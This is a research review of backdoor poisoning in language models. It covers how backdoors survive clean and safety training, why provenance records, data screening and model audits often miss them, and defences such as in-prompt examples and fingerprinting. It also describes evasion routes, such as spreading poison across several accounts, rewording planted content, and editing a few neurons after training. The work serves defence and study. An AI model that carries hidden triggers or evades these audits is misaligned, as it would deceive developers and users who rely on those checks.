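The studies differ in nearly every way that could affect the result. The last column of this table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after clean training.

| Study | Where the backdoor entered | Later clean training | Planted behaviour | Success means | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning on another task | A fixed label | Target label, one attempt | 88–100% → 74–100% |
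| Cui and colleagues, simple trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the same task | Declining to answer | Planted reply, one attempt | 46–100% → 0–70% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Instruction tuning | DPO or RLHF | Complying with harmful requests | Harmful answer, one attempt | Over 90% → near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, simple backdoor | The supplied model | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks | Running a command | Command produced, one attempt | 100% → 7–20% |
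| Hu and colleagues, largest model, file path | Pretraining | Instruction tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks | Running a command | Command produced at least once in 32 attempts | 30% → 93% |

Zhan and colleagues offer the most precise explanation of why some backdoors last, and they tested it within their own set-up. They approximate the effect of one small step of clean training as:

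L′ ≈ L − η (g_b · g_c)

Here *L* is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model links the trigger strongly to the planted behaviour, *L*′ is its value after the step, and η is the step size. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss rise fastest. If they point roughly the same way, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor barely changes.

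On this account, a backdoor should last longer if it starts out strong or if its gradient agrees with that of the clean task. Zhan and colleagues tested both factors by making variants of one poisoned model. With gradient agreement roughly constant, the ASR after clean training was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. Variants with greater agreement also generally had a higher ASR. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because neither factor could be varied entirely in isolation and the formula describes a single training step, whereas the training took 3,000.

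A backdoor's initial attack success rate (ASR) is a poor guide to how long it will survive further training. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in three ways, each reaching an ASR of nearly 100%, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The ASR declined slowly in every case, but at different rates.

The formula may also explain why Xu's backdoors survived further training so well. Learning to recognise hateful posts may have little to do with an instruction about film reviews, so the two gradients may be nearly unrelated. Nobody has measured this for Xu's models, so it is a hypothesis.

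A similar hypothesis could explain the sharpest disagreement, between Sanderson and Hu. Both groups applied DPO using harmlessness judgements from the same public collection. The ASR fell to nearly zero in Sanderson's models, but in Hu's largest model the 32-attempt figure for the file-path trigger went only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Sanderson's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which those judgements train a model not to do. Hu's made it run a command in response to an ordinary request, which the judgements hardly cover.

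The sleeper-agents result also fits this pattern. According to Zhan and colleagues, the planted behaviour was writing vulnerable code, and it survived RLHF that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. On this view, safety training removes the misbehaviour it covers but may not remove other misbehaviour.

There are other possible explanations, however. For DPO, Hu and colleagues used a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the model) a fifth as high as Sanderson's, so their preference training may have been too gentle. They also introduced their poison during pretraining and in much larger quantities. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant both behaviours in the same model at the same stage and then give it the same preference training.

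How success is measured matters most when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. Sanderson and colleagues tested 250 harmful requests once each. At a true ASR of 1%, that test would produce only two or three hits, which counts as near zero. With 32 independent attempts per request, the same 1% rate would give each request a 28% chance of at least one hit.

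## What records of origin and other checks can establish

A developer who finds a backdoor cannot count on further training to remove it. It is more reliable to train again from an unpoisoned model without the poisoned examples, but the developer has to know which examples those are. A record of where each example came from makes them easier to identify.

### A record for one poisoned instruction

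Data provenance means a record of where data came from, who contributed it and how people changed it. Suppose a volunteer sends a public collection a file that pairs a new instruction with 70 favourable film reviews, as in Xu's attack. A good record of that file would have five parts:

1. **Contributor:** the account that sent the file, and whatever the project knows about the person behind it.
2. **Source:** whether the contributor wrote the instruction, copied it or had a model generate it, and which version of the review dataset the file uses.
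3. **Hash:** a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and see whether the file is the same.
4. **Signature:** a code that the contributor makes from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed exactly this file.
5. **Log of changes:** who edited the file, when and how, with the hash before and after each edit.

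The poisoned file passes all of these checks. Its hash matches because nobody has altered the file since the attacker sent it, and its signature is valid because the attacker signed it. Hashes and signatures protect against tampering between contributor and developer, but this file was harmful from the start. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such records improve transparency but "do not independently establish behavioral safety".

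A record of origin becomes useful once someone discovers poisoned examples by other means. The developer can then find everything else that the same account contributed, delete it and retrain. This works only if the developer also recorded which version of the collection went into which model. It also depends on how well the project knows its contributors. An attacker with ten accounts could send seven examples from each, and deleting one account's contributions would leave 63 of the 70 in place.

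Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* that poison is hard to find among trillions of pieces of data, and that retraining can be prohibitively expensive even for a developer who has found it. Repeating a small instruction-tuning run, however, would cost far less than repeating pretraining.

Hashes are better suited to protecting finished models. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending against backdoors, considers an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. It recommends taking checksums (a kind of hash) of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and checking them at each stage of development. Replacing the model changes the file, so comparing hashes will reveal the swap.

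### Audits, guidance and law

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, is one of several bodies that have tried to improve such records. In 2023 it audited more than 1,800 text datasets and traced their sources, creators and licences. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had licence error rates above 50%. The audit dealt with legal rights and attribution, not poisoning, but sites that so often omit or misstate licences are unlikely to record who wrote a particular instruction.

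In May 2025, US security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, non-binding guidance in which poisoning is a central concern. It advises developers to track where their data came from, verify files with hashes and use digital signatures for trusted revisions. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers poisoning and is also voluntary. Its main purpose is to give researchers and developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, rather than to prescribe records of where data came from.

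Of the four measures, only the European Union's is binding. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to exercise their rights, and it describes sources in broad terms. A reader might learn that a developer used a certain public collection, but not that one volunteer had contributed 70 strange examples to it, so the summary is of little use against this kind of poisoning.

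### Screening the data

A record cannot show that the content is harmless, so someone has to examine the content. Xu and colleagues argue that even human inspectors cannot easily distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones when the labels are correct. Their results suggest that the difficulty depends on the instruction. Replacing one word of the original instruction with a synonym was the least conspicuous change they tried, and its average attack success rate (ASR) was only 12.40%. An instruction unrelated to the task averaged 80.43%, but anyone who read it would find it strange. The most effective instructions, at 95.36%, were relevant to the task and resembled legitimate ones, so a hurried reader might well accept them.

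A developer could also count which labels appear with each instruction, since Xu's poisoned one always comes with the target label. If half of the reviews in a dataset are favourable, the chance of 70 randomly chosen reviews all being favourable is:

(1/2)⁷⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²¹

A simple script could find such a pattern without knowing the trigger. But because the count relies on repetition, it would be much less useful in a collection where every example is worded differently. It would also miss attacks that alter the responses instead of the instructions.

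Even training data that passes more sophisticated safety screening can make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### Auditing a finished model

People who download a model often have no access to its training data, so they can only examine the model. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed an audit for the attack in PoisonForge, their earlier benchmark. In this attack, a particular type of task activates the planted behaviour. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning.

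The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(p_f ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_b ‖ m), where m = ½ (p_f + p_b)

Here p_f and p_b are the probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. D ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when the models agree exactly. If there are only two possible next tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 90%, D is about 0.53. The auditor averages D over many prompts for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

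A high average does not prove poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model. For each of the three tasks, the auditor therefore collects 90 responses from each model and looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned.

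Sun and colleagues tried this audit on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. It identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. That rate understates the audit's value, because about half of the attacks had not worked well. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses, the audit identified the right task for 45, or 85%.

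It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Poisoned models may be rare, so most flagged models could be clean. If a company audited 10,000 models, ten of which contained a successful attack, at these rates it would catch eight or nine of them and also flag about 333 clean models. Only about one flagged model in 40 would be poisoned. Thirty clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, since one false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

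The audit cannot work properly without the base model. When the researchers dropped the comparison with that model's responses and gave the audit the right task, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. A record of which base model a publisher started from is therefore useful for running the audit.

The auditor also has to include the poisoned task among the candidates. When it was missing, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Rewording the test prompts reduced the correct reports from 55 to 34, although it also weakened the attacks. One attack that varied the wording of its planted content still succeeded and escaped detection.

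This audit would probably miss Xu's backdoor because its ordinary prompts would not contain the attacker's instruction. It also checks for unusual repeated content in open-ended answers, but Xu's models gave a normal label such as "positive".

A scanner for fixed triggers suits instruction attacks better. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that models tend to memorise poisoned examples and often reproduce them. Their scanner generates text from the model under 510 settings, collects strings that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would. It needs only the model's files, not a base model or any knowledge of the trigger. It also does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

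Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on their own models. It flagged two of the four models with an explicit trigger and none of the 18 with task-level poisoning. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text from all 18, but these models had no trigger string for the scanner to reconstruct.

Backdoors triggered by a topic are hard to find for a similar reason. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 texts that a backdoored model generated without a prompt was related to its trigger topic. This test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, so it shows how rare such text is but not how often the scanner would fail. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post about triggers defined by meaning, reports success on toy backdoors and failure in more realistic settings.

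### Correct examples at the time of use

A developer who suspects a backdoor but cannot find or remove it can still try to suppress it, for example by putting a few worked examples with correct answers in the prompt before the user's request. Language models readily imitate examples in a prompt, and that tendency may outweigh the planted association.

Xu and colleagues tested this on poisoned versions of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, with two examples per label. The figures are attack success rates.

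| Dataset | Base model | Base model with examples | Chat model | Chat model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 48.6% | 76.3% | 42.2% |
| Hate speech | 83.3% | 64.3% | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| Tweets | 84.4% | 33.6% | 72.2% | 10.4% |

The examples helped in every case, but an attack that still works on almost half of film reviews is a serious problem. Mo and colleagues, including Xu, got better results with a smaller model, FLAN-T5. With one example per label, the attack success rate fell below 1% for five of six instruction attacks on TREC, the dataset of questions.

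They also tested attacks that alter the text. They poisoned 10% of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, then gave the model five examples per label with an explanation of each answer. On TREC, the success rate of an attack based on unusual sentence structure fell from 100% to 0.2%. On film reviews, the success rate of an attack that inserts a fixed sentence fell only from 99.01% to 52.85%. The protection also reduced accuracy on ordinary TREC questions from 97.2% to 88.6% in the sentence-structure test.

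Asking a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to check its own first answer reduced the success rate of an instruction attack on film reviews from 100% to 1.21%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. This method needs no worked examples, so it is easier to use when a developer does not know what users will ask. Relevant examples are much harder to choose for a general assistant than for a film-review classifier, and they make prompts longer and more expensive to run.

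Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its answer is correct, because any wording could be a trigger and nobody can rule them all out. Xu's poisoned examples have correct answers, so they would count as clean too. Mo's experiments took examples from an unaltered dataset, so they do not show how well the defence works when the examples come from the poisoned collection.

Filtering the input did much less. When Xu and colleagues tried ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, it lowered the ASR of their strongest attack on film reviews by only about one percentage point. Blocking a known bad instruction may not be enough, because in a test with instructions rewritten as encoded or compressed text, the first 10% of the instruction could still activate the backdoor. SEAM, which trains the model on random labels to make it forget the poison, worked but damaged the model's normal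 performance.

### Proving where a model came from

The same persistence can help a publisher prove that it owns a model. In "Instructional Fingerprinting", the publisher trains its model to return a chosen text when given a secret key. If someone trains the model further and releases it under another name, the publisher can enter the key and check whether that text comes back. Xu and colleagues reported that the fingerprint could survive further training by users.

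In *MEraser* (2025), Zhang and colleagues reported completely removing backdoor-based fingerprints from several models while preserving the models' performance. A missing fingerprint therefore does not show that a model is original, although one that still works is good evidence of where the model came from.

A working fingerprint proves only the model's origin. A publisher who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned instructions could still fingerprint it, and the fingerprint would work just as well. To learn anything about the training data, a buyer would also need the data's provenance records.

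Good data records don't prove that a model is safe either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can add by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. This requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Checking every training example would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker changes the model after training. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can identify these edits.

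Microsoft's security researchers now treat data and models as parts of the same supply-chain problem. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

### What a developer can verify

A developer who trains on a third-party instruction collection can verify that the files match the published version and that the labels fit the texts. With good records, the developer can also see which account sent each instruction. Reading all the instructions is also feasible. At one minute each, the roughly 2,000 in PromptSource would take about 33 hours, while the 52,000 examples that Shu and colleagues used in their experiments on altered responses would take about 867 hours, or five months of full-time work. Instruction attacks are easier to defend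 against in this respect than attacks on responses, because an honest collection usually has far fewer instructions than examples.

Records and tests cannot establish what a contributor intended, whether two accounts belong to the same person, or whether an odd-looking instruction is malicious or just badly written. After training, the developer can test the model for suspected triggers and compare it with its base model, but a clean result covers only the kinds of backdoor those tests can find.

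Someone who downloads a finished model can verify less. A hash and signature can confirm that the file came from the publisher unchanged, and a scan may find a fixed trigger. But if the publisher has not released the training data, outsiders cannot check its account of where that data came from.
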